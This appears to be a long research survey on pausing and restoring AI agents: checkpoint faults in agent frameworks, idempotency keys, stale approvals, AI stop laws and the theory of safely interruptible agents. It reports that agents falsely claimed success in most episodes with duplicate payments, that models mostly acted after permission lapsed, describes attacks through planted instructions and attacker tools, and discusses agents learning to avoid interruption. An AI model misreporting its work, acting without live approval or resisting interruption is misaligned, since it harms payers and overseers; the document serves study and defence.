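| LangGraph | 1.2.9 | Repeats finished work after a kill, ignores a changed answer, saves invalid state, and lets several simultaneous callers use one approval |
| CrewAI | 1.15.2 | Repeats finished steps after a restore, although its documentation promises not to |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | 2.22.2 | Passes with one way of waiting for a person; with another, repeats the work before the wait, as its documentation warns |
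| pydantic-graph | 1.107.1 | Cannot resume after a crash in the middle of a node |
| AutoGen AgentChat | 0.7.5 | Repeats no effects after a restore and rejects saved state that someone has altered |

Khan found the CrewAI fault only because the test counted effects separately. One step finished and the next crashed. After the restore, the run's own counter ended at 11, as it would have without a crash, but the first step had run twice. CrewAI had rebuilt the state from its starting values. If the step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice while the saved state looked correct.

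After a crash in the middle of a node, pydantic-graph cannot load the file it saved. This is safe only in the sense that nothing happens twice. A kill between nodes does not cause this loading problem.

Khan also ran the same kind of workload on DBOS 2.27.0, which passed every test, including a kill while the run waited for a person. Answering the question took 2.9 to 5.0 times as long with DBOS as with the checkpointer it would replace. Khan did not test Temporal.

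### Finished work that runs again

Khan found that putting payments into separately recorded tasks, as LangChain advises, does not stop a LangGraph run from repeating them if it is killed and resumed. Khan let a task finish, waited until its result was in storage, killed the process and resumed the run in a new one. The task ran again with both SQLite and Postgres. A run with two tasks made five writes to storage, and a kill after any of the first four led to repeated work.

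Two milder interruptions did not cause repeats. Tasks that had finished before an `interrupt()` did not run again after someone answered it. When one of two parallel branches failed with an error and the same process retried, the branch that had finished did not run again either. A developer who tests only pauses and ordinary errors would therefore conclude that each task runs once.

Suppose the purchasing agent's payment and email are two tasks in one node. If someone kills the process after the payment's result is stored but before the node finishes, resuming the thread could pay the supplier again.

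### A changed answer that has no effect

Khan paused a LangGraph run at a question, answered `True`, then went back to the same checkpoint and answered `False`. Both calls returned the result for `True`. LangGraph stored the second answer but never used it, because it looks up the first answer it recorded. This makes accidentally repeating an answer harmless, but it also prevents anyone from changing the answer. Khan found the fault in all five releases tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9.

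The problem also appeared with real models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the first answer in all 40 attempts with each model, and the tool ran again with the old value.

This makes it dangerous to return the purchasing agent to the question. If the manager approves a forged invoice and an operator then restores the thread to that question and answers "reject" in the same call, the agent may make a second payment. Deleting the thread avoids the problem.

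LangGraph also saved a list of texts containing an empty value, which violated the developer's declared format. When this happened partway through a graph, an error appeared one super-step later, and calls to read the thread then failed too, so an operator investigating a stopped agent could be unable to read its state.

### Sixteen callers and one approval

In LangGraph, answering a finished run a second time does nothing, but if two processes answer the same open question at once, the node behind it can run twice. Khan tested this with two processes sharing a database. The node ran twice in all ten repetitions, and neither process reported an error.

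Khan then varied the number of callers from 2 to 16 and spread their arrivals over as much as 25 milliseconds, with both SQLite and Postgres. In 36 of the 40 combinations, every caller triggered the effect in every repetition. In the other four, at least 93.3% of callers triggered it on average. When 16 callers arrived together, one approval produced 16 effects in all ten repetitions. Over 400 repetitions, the effect happened 2,628 times instead of 400.

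The danger lasts about as long as the node takes to run. The table gives the average share of four callers who got through on SQLite. The correct value is 0.25, because only one caller should get through.

| Time the node takes | Callers arrive together | Spread over 0.1 s | Spread over 0.5 s | Spread over 1 s | Spread over 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
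| 0.5 s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| 2 s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A payment node that waits two seconds for the bank leaves the approval open for about two seconds to other callers, including callers on other machines. When a node took five seconds, two callers on separate hosts both triggered the effect in all 10 repetitions.

This happens because LangGraph does not mark the question as answered until the node's super-step ends, so each process reads that the question is open and starts the node. The saved state afterwards shows one ordinary run, so the extra payment would appear only in the bank's records. Khan tested the library, not LangChain's Agent Server, which queues simultaneous answers by default. With that queue, later answers should reach a run that has already finished, which is harmless.

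Khan's first repair made each caller claim the question when LangGraph wrote the answer to storage. It failed because the node was already running by then, so the losing caller got an error only after causing the effect. The second repair makes each caller claim the question earlier, when LangGraph reads the saved state, by trying to insert the same row into a table that allows it only once. One caller succeeds, and the others get an error before any node runs. In Khan's tests of this repair, the effect happened once in each of the ten repetitions on both databases, and also only once with callers on two machines.

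Khan published the repair in a package called REMIT, where it is off by default from version 0.1.2. LangGraph uses the same call to inspect a thread and to resume it, so an operator who only looks at a paused thread could claim the question and block the real answer unless they mark the read as an inspection. The repair needs one shared database and synchronous storage, and Khan did not test it during a network split. The package can also fix the ignored second answer and refuse invalid state, but Khan reports no result showing a fix for the work that LangGraph repeats after a kill.

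These tests show that the faults exist in particular versions, but not how often they occur in practice. Khan set up the collisions deliberately, and the recorded effects were ledger entries, not bank payments. Even where 40 runs with real models showed no fault, the true fault rate could be as high as 9%.

### Old state in a changed world

Khan asked whether frameworks keep their promises about resuming. Wu and colleagues asked what can go wrong when a restore works exactly as designed. In their model, where the outside world never rolls back, a recovery is safe if everything it carries forward could have occurred together in one uninterrupted run. They describe five ways to break this condition:

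- State is missing from the checkpoint. For example, the agent remembers that a file passed its tests, but the file comes back in an older version.
- Two parts of the checkpoint come from different moments, such as files from before a repair and a conversation from after it.
- The outside world has changed, as when the supplier withdraws an invoice that the restored state treats as valid.
- The replay takes a different path. A model might call the invoice a forgery the first time and genuine the second, so someone who keeps restoring the run can wait for the answer they want.
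- The restored state has no record of an external effect, such as a payment that the bank has already made.

They ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, 1,735 executions in all, with DeepSeek-v4 as the model. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, and AgentBench, which covers databases, system commands and a simulated household. For each execution, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and counted a failure if the mismatch affected anything that could change the task's outcome. The table gives the share of each system's 347 executions in which each type of failure occurred.

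| System | State missing | Parts inconsistent | Outside world changed | Replay differed | Effect forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | under 1% |
| All five | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

LangGraph and CrewAI lose files outside their saved state. Hermes, a general-purpose agent that saves project files, and Cline can restore files and conversation from different moments. E2B avoids both problems by saving the whole machine, but its replays still diverged in half of the executions.

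The last column understates the risk to an agent that makes payments, because few of the benchmark tasks touched an outside service. Wu and colleagues therefore built 96 small workflows that paid someone, sent a message or changed a resource, and made each one fail between taking the action and recording it. When the workflow acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96 cases, typically because the agent repeated the action. Recording first did not help, and recovery went wrong in 93 cases because the agent could skip an action it had never taken.

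Vague wording in the saved state also causes problems. The researchers found 1,357 references whose meaning depended on when they were read, including 222 uses of "now". If the purchasing agent saves "pay the current balance" and waits three days, the amount may change. Saving the invoice number and "4,000 euros" avoids this.

Wu and colleagues also demonstrated three harms, each of which needed an attacker who already controlled something the agent relied on:

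- Hermes released a repository containing malware. This relied on malicious instructions that the agent had loaded, and on a restore that brought back the infected files but kept the result of the security check.
- Cline forwarded mail from a real mailbox instead of a test one. This relied on an attacker's tool in the workflow, and on a mail service that applied requests to whichever mailbox was selected at the time.
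- A LangGraph agent paid an invoice twice under one approval. This relied on an attacker's receipt service, on having the payment and the receipt check in one node, and on the lack of a stable idempotency key.

The attacker did not alter a checkpoint in any of these cases. The researchers also turned 30 of their benchmark findings into attacks, and all 30 worked.

Every execution in the main experiment included a deliberate restore, so the percentages are not rates for agents in use. The systems also created checkpoints at different times, so the table is not a ranking of them.

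### What an idempotency key fixes

An idempotency key built from the invoice number prevents most of the duplicates above. If two callers resume the purchasing agent and both send the key "invoice-1047", the bank pays once.

Checking the bank's records before paying is a weaker protection, and *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves why. Suppose a payment request times out and the bank's list shows no payment. The request may have been lost or may still be on its way, and the agent can't tell which. An agent that pays again whenever the list is empty will finish the job if the request was lost, but it will pay twice if the request arrives late. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. If a request can take 10 minutes and the bank's list lags by 3, the agent has to wait 13 minutes before checking. An operator who checks with the bank straight after a kill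 could likewise find nothing and see the payment appear later.

Li tested nine models on simulated services in 25,930 episodes. The strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of episodes when a check could reveal what had happened, but in 56% when the first request was still on its way. Offering a key on every write cut the overall rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had sent its first request without a key or changed the key when it retried. Agents reported success in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, so they could not be relied on to notice duplicates.

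A key written by the model is more likely to change after a restore. In *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent transferred money through a simulated bank that recognised repeated reference numbers. After each restore, the model made up a new number, and the bank paid again in all 10 trials. In 10 trials without a restore, there were no duplicate payments. Ordinary code should therefore generate the key.

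A key also has limits whatever number is chosen. The bank must still have it on record when the run resumes. If the supplier corrects an invoice and keeps the same number, the old key can block a legitimate payment. In Li's simulated billing service, which follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, reusing a key with a different amount produces an error. Most importantly, the key shows only whether the bank has received the request before, so the bank will still make a first payment on a withdrawn invoice.

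### Approvals that have gone stale

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for permission that was valid at one step but becomes outdated as the work continues. An expiry date solves only part of this problem, because the task can end or change before then. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) adds that an approval can be authentic but stale, and recommends checking it again immediately before the action.

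LangChain and the OpenHands toolkit for coding agents carry out approved calls without rechecking the approval or the state of the outside world, according to *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026). The study also examined 17 security faults, since fixed, in three deployed agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover the action the agent took, and in 5, the approval remained in effect after the facts behind it had changed.

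An approval can fail for more than one reason. In the purchasing agent's case, the manager may take back the approval or the supplier may withdraw the invoice. Either can happen without the other, so checking for only one misses the other.

Checking separately that an approval is live and that an approval names the current version is still not enough. Suppose the manager approves version 1 of an invoice, for 4,000 euros. The supplier then sends version 2, for 9,000 euros, and the manager approves it but later withdraws that approval. The first check passes because the approval of version 1 is still live, and the second passes because the withdrawn approval names version 2, yet no live approval covers the 9,000 euros. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval that is live, refers to the current facts and matches the exact action.

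A manager can also withdraw approval after the agent checks it but before the agent pays. Santos-Grueiro's design makes the check part of the payment. Where separate services hold the approval and the payment, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use permit, and the payment service uses it up as it pays. In tests with LangChain, the design refused 28 actions that the ordinary path carried out without authority, and it added less than a millisecond on average.

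Leaving the check to the model was less reliable. When notified that they no longer had permission, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models prevented nearly all unauthorized actions, while Qwen and Gemma prevented fewer. Without a notice, all five models mostly went ahead, even when they could have used one of their tools to discover the change.

A restore can also revive an approval that someone has already used. ACRFence describes a single-use approval token that reappears when an employee restores the agent to a point before it used the token. A server that checked only the token's signature accepted it again in both attempts, while a server that kept a list of used tokens refused it. The researchers propose placing a recorder between the agent and its tools. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the recorded ones, return the old result for a repeat, and block a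 changed request until someone explicitly starts a new branch. They have not built this system, and they warn that the second model could make mistakes.

### Two callers and a withdrawn invoice

Wednesday's two callers show how these protections differ. If the agent runs on Python LangGraph in "sync" mode and stopped before sending any request to the bank, the latest checkpoint contains the approval and lists the payment as next. Each caller makes an empty call. Khan tested simultaneous answers to an open question, not simultaneous empty calls, but the result is probably the same because the library has no step that reserves the checkpoint for one caller.

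The table shows how many payments are made if both callers reach the payment node at the same time. In the last column, the withdrawal has been recorded before either caller resumes.

| Protection | Invoice still valid: one payment due | Invoice withdrawn: none due |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Random key created inside the payment node | 2 | 2 |
| Key built from the invoice number | 1 | 1 |
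| Lock that admits one caller | 1 | 1 |
| Check of the invoice's status before paying | 2 | 0 |
| Key from the invoice number, plus the status check | 1 | 0 |

Khan's repair would not act as the lock here because it claims only checkpoints with an open question, and the manager has already answered. The status check would also miss a withdrawal that arrived between the check and the payment, unless the payment service checked the status and made the payment in one step.

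If the operator had paused a Temporal run with Workflow Pause instead, both callers would send an unpause command to the same open run. The run should then schedule the payment only once, but it would still do so based on the stale approval.

### Checking a restore before allowing it

A runtime could also decide whether a restore is safe before performing it. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase and authorizes a payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to compare R with supplier L. The restored state has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent could ask for approval again or pay both suppliers.

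Their runtime keeps a record that the agent cannot change. It contains:

- the structure of the task and the results it still has to deliver;
- which calls refer to the same action;
- past authorizations and the progress of each call;
- the rules for calls that overlap with the restore.

The researchers prove that leaving out any of these can make a situation where a restore is safe look identical to one where it is not. The checker uses the record to list every way the task could finish within the rules. It then repeatedly removes any that could leave a required result impossible to complete, until there are no more to remove. The runtime allows exactly the ways that remain. If none remain, the checker produces a proof that no safe way exists. In tests with up to 128 possible results, accepting a restore took at most 53 milliseconds.

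For the purchasing agent, the runtime would detect that both callers are requesting the same payment and would reuse the first authorization for the second request. This depends on every tool call passing through the runtime. The proof assistant Lean has verified a finite core of the method, and the tests covered the checker, not agents in use.

The checker can also detect a withdrawal only through its rules or its record. If the supplier withdraws the invoice by emailing the accounts department, the checker's answer stays the same until someone enters the change.

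## What do laws and safety standards require of a stop?

Several AI laws require companies to be able to stop a system, but they rarely specify how long the stop must last or who may end it. Rules for industrial machines are much clearer about restarting. Among AI proposals, an American bill called the FRONTIER Act comes closest to those rules.

### Seven binding stop rules out of forty

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. It counted a stop requirement as binding if it let a public authority order a halt, obliged a company to carry one out, or made developers build in the ability to halt. Seven instruments contained a binding stop requirement: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two Chinese measures and two South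 Korean acts.

Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Counting them as one instrument makes the proportion seven out of 28. The survey also leaves out rules for activities older than AI, such as vehicle codes, and those may include restart rules.

Of the seven laws, only the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean acts apply to an AI system in operation. The others apply to a service or its use. In California, for example, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-made content. The customer must then stop using the system, but it keeps running for everyone else.

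Perez found no instrument that specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. In 2026, Anthropic returned two models to service without such a rule. In June, the US Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the safeguard bypass the government had cited. The government checked the remedy, but it was acting under export controls, and no AI law set the conditions for the models' return.

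### Six places to halt an agent

A law that requires a system to stop must also identify what has to stop. This is difficult for an agent because different companies usually control its parts. Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent. The table applies them to the purchasing agent on Temporal while it waits for its manager. The last column shows what happens if the manager approves the invoice after the halt.

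| Place | Usually controlled by | After the manager approves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | The agent pays, because it already has the model's verdict |
| Connections to tools and services | The company using the agent | No payment while the bank connection is cut, but a retry may pay later |
| The server running the agent's program | That company or its cloud provider | Another worker pays, or the approval waits until a worker starts |
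| The servers running the model | Model provider | The agent pays |
| The processors under the model | Chip maker or regulator | The agent pays |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | If the company's own servers lose power, the payment waits until they restart |

The three halts that affect only the model do nothing here, because the agent makes no further calls to it. The other three delay the payment at best. Perez presents the list as a schematic that leaves some places out. For durable runtimes, the most important omission is the saved run, where a Temporal pause or termination takes effect.

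According to Perez, no instrument in force covers the servers, processors or power supply that a deployment runs on. None provides for a halt at several places at once or specifies the order in which to carry out a stop.

Perez also analysed 1,213 reported incidents of harm involving AI and found that nothing stopped the system in 972 of them. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical control acting in real time. Most came from a company withdrawing its system, a government agency, a court or a provider cutting off service. Among systems that acted autonomously, there were 35 cases where a stop was possible but absent, and in 30 of them someone would first have had to build the technical means to stop the system.

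Those 30 cases are weak evidence about software like the purchasing agent, because 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. Two language models did the initial coding, and they agreed in only about 60% of incidents on whether a stop had been feasible.

### The EU's "safe state"

The EU AI Act sets its strictest operating duties for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must enable the people overseeing the system to interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state".

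The purchasing agent is probably not a high-risk system, because the Act's list covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be on the list. If an overseer stops such an agent after it has emailed rejections to half of the unsuccessful applicants, the runtime still holds the other rejections, ready to send if anyone resumes the run. The Act does not define a safe state, so it is unclear whether the agent is in one. Perez argues that the answer depends on which part someone stopped and what remained after the stop.

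Article 14 also does not specify how long a halt must last or who may end it. Recital 73, an introductory passage, calls for built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself", which would seem to rule out an agent unpausing its own run. However, recitals guide interpretation and do not create duties.

Article 26(5) applies to the deployer, the organisation using the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the national authority, and "suspend the use of that system". In the recruitment example, the employer would have to suspend its use of the whole system, which could include hundreds of runs and the schedule that starts new ones.

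The article does not set an end to the suspension, so the employer could apparently resume once it no longer saw a risk. Perez calls this kind of provision self-judging because the regulated company decides whether the threshold for stopping has been crossed. The deployer also depends on the provider's instructions and may have no independent way to discover a fault.

If the national authority finds that a system presents a risk and does not comply with the Act, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The authority has no power to press the stop button itself. The Act requires the companies involved to notify one another and the authority, but Perez points out that nobody has to confirm that a system has stopped running.

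Responsibility can also move away from the company that is technically able to act. A software vendor that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's duties. The original developer may still run the underlying model, but the Act then mainly requires it to cooperate, share information and give technical access so that the vendor can show compliance. Perez notes that these duties are not aimed at stopping the system.

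The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. By default, Temporal retains history for 30 days and Cloudflare for seven, so a company that relies on a runtime's history for these logs would have to extend the period or copy them elsewhere. After a serious incident, a provider must notify the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A stop that deletes checkpoints could conflict with both duties.

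These duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Suspension in Vietnam, South Korea and China

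Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, has the wording closest to a pause. After a serious incident, Article 12 requires developers and providers to take technical measures to "rectify, temporarily suspend, or recall the system", in the government's unofficial English translation. State agencies can also require "temporary suspension, recall, or reassessment".

"Temporarily" implies that the system may return, but the article sets no time limit and does not specify who decides when the suspension ends. The article offers reassessment as an alternative to suspension, not as a condition for ending one, though it could serve as a test before restarting. For systems already running when the law took effect, a transitional rule lets the authority request "suspension or termination". The drafters evidently distinguished the two, but the rule does not explain how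 they differ.

In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. No rule covers the end of the shutdown. Perez doubts the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole government with no dedicated body to use it.

China's 2026 measures on human-like chatbots require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit functions or stop the service, and to store the relevant records. Perez found no other stop provision in force that covers what to preserve. Regulators can order corrections and suspend services, and they can order a provider that refuses to make the corrections to stop the service altogether. This implies that a provider can keep its service by correcting the fault, but the measures do not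 specify what evidence would end a suspension.

### Shutdown orders in American bills

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems. An early state proposal, California's S.B. 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown". It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, the model itself and all derivatives the developer controls. The definition set no duration, so a one-hour halt would seem to meet it. Developers would also have had to describe in advance when they would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

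Representative Ted Lieu proposed a federal power in a U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It entered U.S. House of Representatives records as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The bill would require covered companies to be able to do four things:

- stop inference, the running of a trained model to produce output;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use;
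- shut the technology down.

In a separate list of graduated responses, the bill treats suspending a system and shutting it down as different measures, but it defines neither.

The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, and systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. It would not cover the purchasing agent's owner, but it might cover the company that supplies the agent's model. If that company stopped inference during step 2, the model call would fail. Temporal's default policy would keep retrying the call, and the run would continue once the model came back. If an order were lifted for every customer at once, many such agents could resume without their operators doing anything.

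The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after a "covered incident", which includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction and unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The company would have to "preserve the model weights and telemetry", notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review.

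Preserving the weights protects evidence and makes a later restart possible. But the customer or another company may hold the purchasing agent's checkpoints or event history, so the order might not protect the records needed to investigate a particular run.

The bill sets neither an expiry date for an order nor conditions for resuming. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not decide within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill provides no procedure for a company to request permission to restart if it repairs the fault two months later.

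### A bill that regulates the restart

The July 2026 text of another U.S. House bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), does contain such a procedure. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives the bill's number as H.R. 9925. Most of the bill concerns transparency, audits and incident reports, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, calls it "a visibility bill at heart". But its section on emergency orders would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

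Each order would have to "state the criteria for rescission", and the Secretary would have to lift it once the company met them or the risk had passed. The company could apply to have the order lifted at any time and would get a decision within 14 days. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but could decide without that official's agreement. The bill specifies who may allow a restart and requires the evidence to be set out in advance, both of which Perez found missing from the law in force.

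Orders would also expire. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and less if the company wins or loses an early hearing. A final order lasts 90 days. If the Secretary issued the final order on day 44, the suspension would end on day

44 + 90 = 134

unless the Secretary renewed it on the basis of new findings. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this renewal requires "a fresh finding".

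A stop order that expires unless officials renew it is the opposite of a latched stop. Expiry protects a company from an order that officials have forgotten or can no longer justify. But if officials missed the renewal deadline, the company could restart the model even if the risk remained. Some researchers have proposed the reverse default for AI chips, which would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator kept renewing their authorisation. Perez points out that this leaves open who would decide on renewal and on what evidence.

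The FRONTIER Act also addresses attempts to get around an order with a new version of the model. Unless the order says otherwise, it covers versions made by fine-tuning or merging, and later models trained substantially on the suspended model's output. A similar problem arises on a smaller scale in Temporal, where terminating a run does not by default prevent a new one from starting under the same workflow ID. The bill's maximum civil penalty is $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, and a willful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

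The sponsors have since revised the bill, so these details may have changed. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, compares the revised version with two other proposals, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. MONITOR would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and SAFE AI would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Both measures concern releasing or developing a model, not restarting an agent's saved run.

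### Voluntary standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Its item MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use, and for organisations to assign responsibility for doing so. A company could also use that assignment to name who may restart an agent, but the item does not require this.

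Company policies mostly concern whether to develop or release a model. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, moved the model to isolated test environments, and continued developing it there. Perez uses the case to show how little a "pause" can cover. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is more practical for operators. Under it, developers must document how to roll a system back or turn off features, and how long each change takes to reach every endpoint.

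The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), is a statement of scientific agreement that draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It imposes no legal duty. Its companion report on agents lists interruptibility as the eighth of ten principles, which also include least privilege, auditability and human oversight. The main report treats the ability to intervene in a running agent as a research priority, so the contributors do not regard the problem as solved. Bengio and colleagues also stress that no single party can make agents safe, because responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects.

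The table compares these texts on the three points that matter for a saved run.

| Text | What must stop | For how long | Who may allow a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The high-risk system | Not set | Not set |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer's use of the system | Not set | Not set |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | The system, after a serious incident | "Temporarily" | Not set |
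| South Korea, emergency shutdown | The technology or service | Not set | Not set |
| S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | Training, the model and its derivatives | Not set | Not set |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The model, or access to it | Not set | Not set, apart from an early appeal |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026 text) | Development, deployment or internal use of the model | Up to 45 days, then 90 at a time | The Secretary of Commerce, or anyone once the order lapses |
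| NIST MANAGE 2.4 (voluntary) | A system not working as intended | Not set | Not set |

### How machine safety regulates restarting

Machine safety rules treat releasing a stop and restarting the machine as separate acts. The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires most machines to have an emergency stop. Once someone has pressed it, the stop command must remain in force until someone deliberately releases the device, and "disengaging the device must not restart the machinery but only permit restarting". A person must then start the machine with a separate control. In Temporal, by contrast, lifting a Workflow Pause also restarts the run.

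The directive also prohibits a machine from starting unexpectedly when its power returns after a failure. Durable runtimes, by contrast, are designed to resume runs automatically after a failure. The directive does allow a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself after a stoppage if this creates no hazard. Reading the invoice again would probably pass that kind of test, but resending a payment that may already have reached the bank would not.

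An emergency stop keeps the machine stopped, but the rule does not specify who may release it. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's lockout standard does specify who may release a machine stopped for maintenance. When workers service a machine that could injure them if it started unexpectedly, each worker puts a lock on the switch or valve that cuts off its energy, and the lock must be removed "by the employee who applied the device".

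There is an exception when the worker who applied the lock is unavailable. The employer can direct someone else to remove it if the employer has a documented procedure and has trained people to follow it. The employer must check that the worker is not on site, make all reasonable efforts to contact them, and make sure they know the lock was removed before they resume work there. This keeps an absent worker from blocking a machine forever without letting colleagues remove the lock just because they want the machine running.

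Three other parts of the standard would suit saved runs:

- **Separate locks.** When several people work on one machine, each has a lock or its equivalent, and the machine stays off until the last one is removed. If Temporal's activity pauses worked this way, an operator ending a pause for a bank outage could not also release a payment that a colleague had stopped over a suspected forgery.
- **Stored energy.** Workers must make pressure, springs and other stored energy safe before they begin. For the purchasing agent, the equivalents would be an approval waiting in the history, a pending retry and a schedule about to start another run.
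- **Checks before restarting.** Someone must inspect the area, make sure that people are clear of the machine and notify those affected. The operator of the purchasing agent could ask the bank about earlier payments and tell the manager that the run is about to continue.

Neither machine rule applies to invoice software, because both exist to prevent physical injury. An agent also needs a check that its task is still valid, because an approval can become outdated during a pause, whereas a locked machine stays much as the workers left it.

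Perez similarly proposes that emergency orders against AI expire after a short period unless renewed, and that each order specify the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they are met. Companies would have to authenticate stop commands so that an impostor could not use them to take over a system. The agent would have no control over the mechanism that enforces the commands.

Perez also proposes delaying the final effect of some actions, for example by holding a transfer before settlement. If the bank held the purchasing agent's 4,000 euros for a day, an operator who discovered the forgery an hour later could still cancel the payment.

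## Does the theory of shutdown count a pause as a shutdown?

The theory only partly counts a pause as a shutdown. Some models of whether an AI agent would accept being stopped treat the stop as an interruption, after which the agent carries on, and this is close to a pause. Others treat shutdown as the last event, so they don't cover resuming. Most of the results about why an agent might resist depend on how much it loses by being stopped, and it usually loses less from a pause than from a termination. No published experiment seems to compare the two.

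### Interruptions that end

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. They were concerned that such an agent would learn to avoid the people who interrupt it. In their example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for going outside to 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors, although its designers care more about the boxes outside.

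Their remedy makes an interruption a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. Let π(a|h) be the probability that the agent picks action a after history h, and let π_INT be its behaviour during an interruption, such as standing still. The interruptible agent then acts according to

θ·I(h)·π_INT(a|h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a|h)

I(h) is high when the situation calls for an interruption, for example because an operator has sent a signal. θ limits how often the interruption takes effect, and it rises towards 1 over time so that early interruptions don't prevent the agent from exploring. An agent is safely interruptible if it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

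Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both estimate the value Q of each action in each state. After an action that earns reward r and leads to state s′, they move the estimate towards these targets, where γ is the discount on later rewards:

- **Q-learning:** r + γ × the value of the best action in s′
- **Sarsa:** r + γ × the value of the action the agent actually takes in s′

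Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, including that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. They proved that Sarsa is not. If an operator forces a bad action in the next state, s′, Sarsa counts that action in its value estimate, while Q-learning ignores it. In their example, an agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying where it is, or 1 per step by moving to a state where an operator sometimes forces it into an action that earns nothing. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2 without interruptions. If the operator intervenes at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so a Sarsa agent learns to avoid that state. A small change fixes this by having Sarsa update its estimate during an interruption with an action it would have chosen itself.

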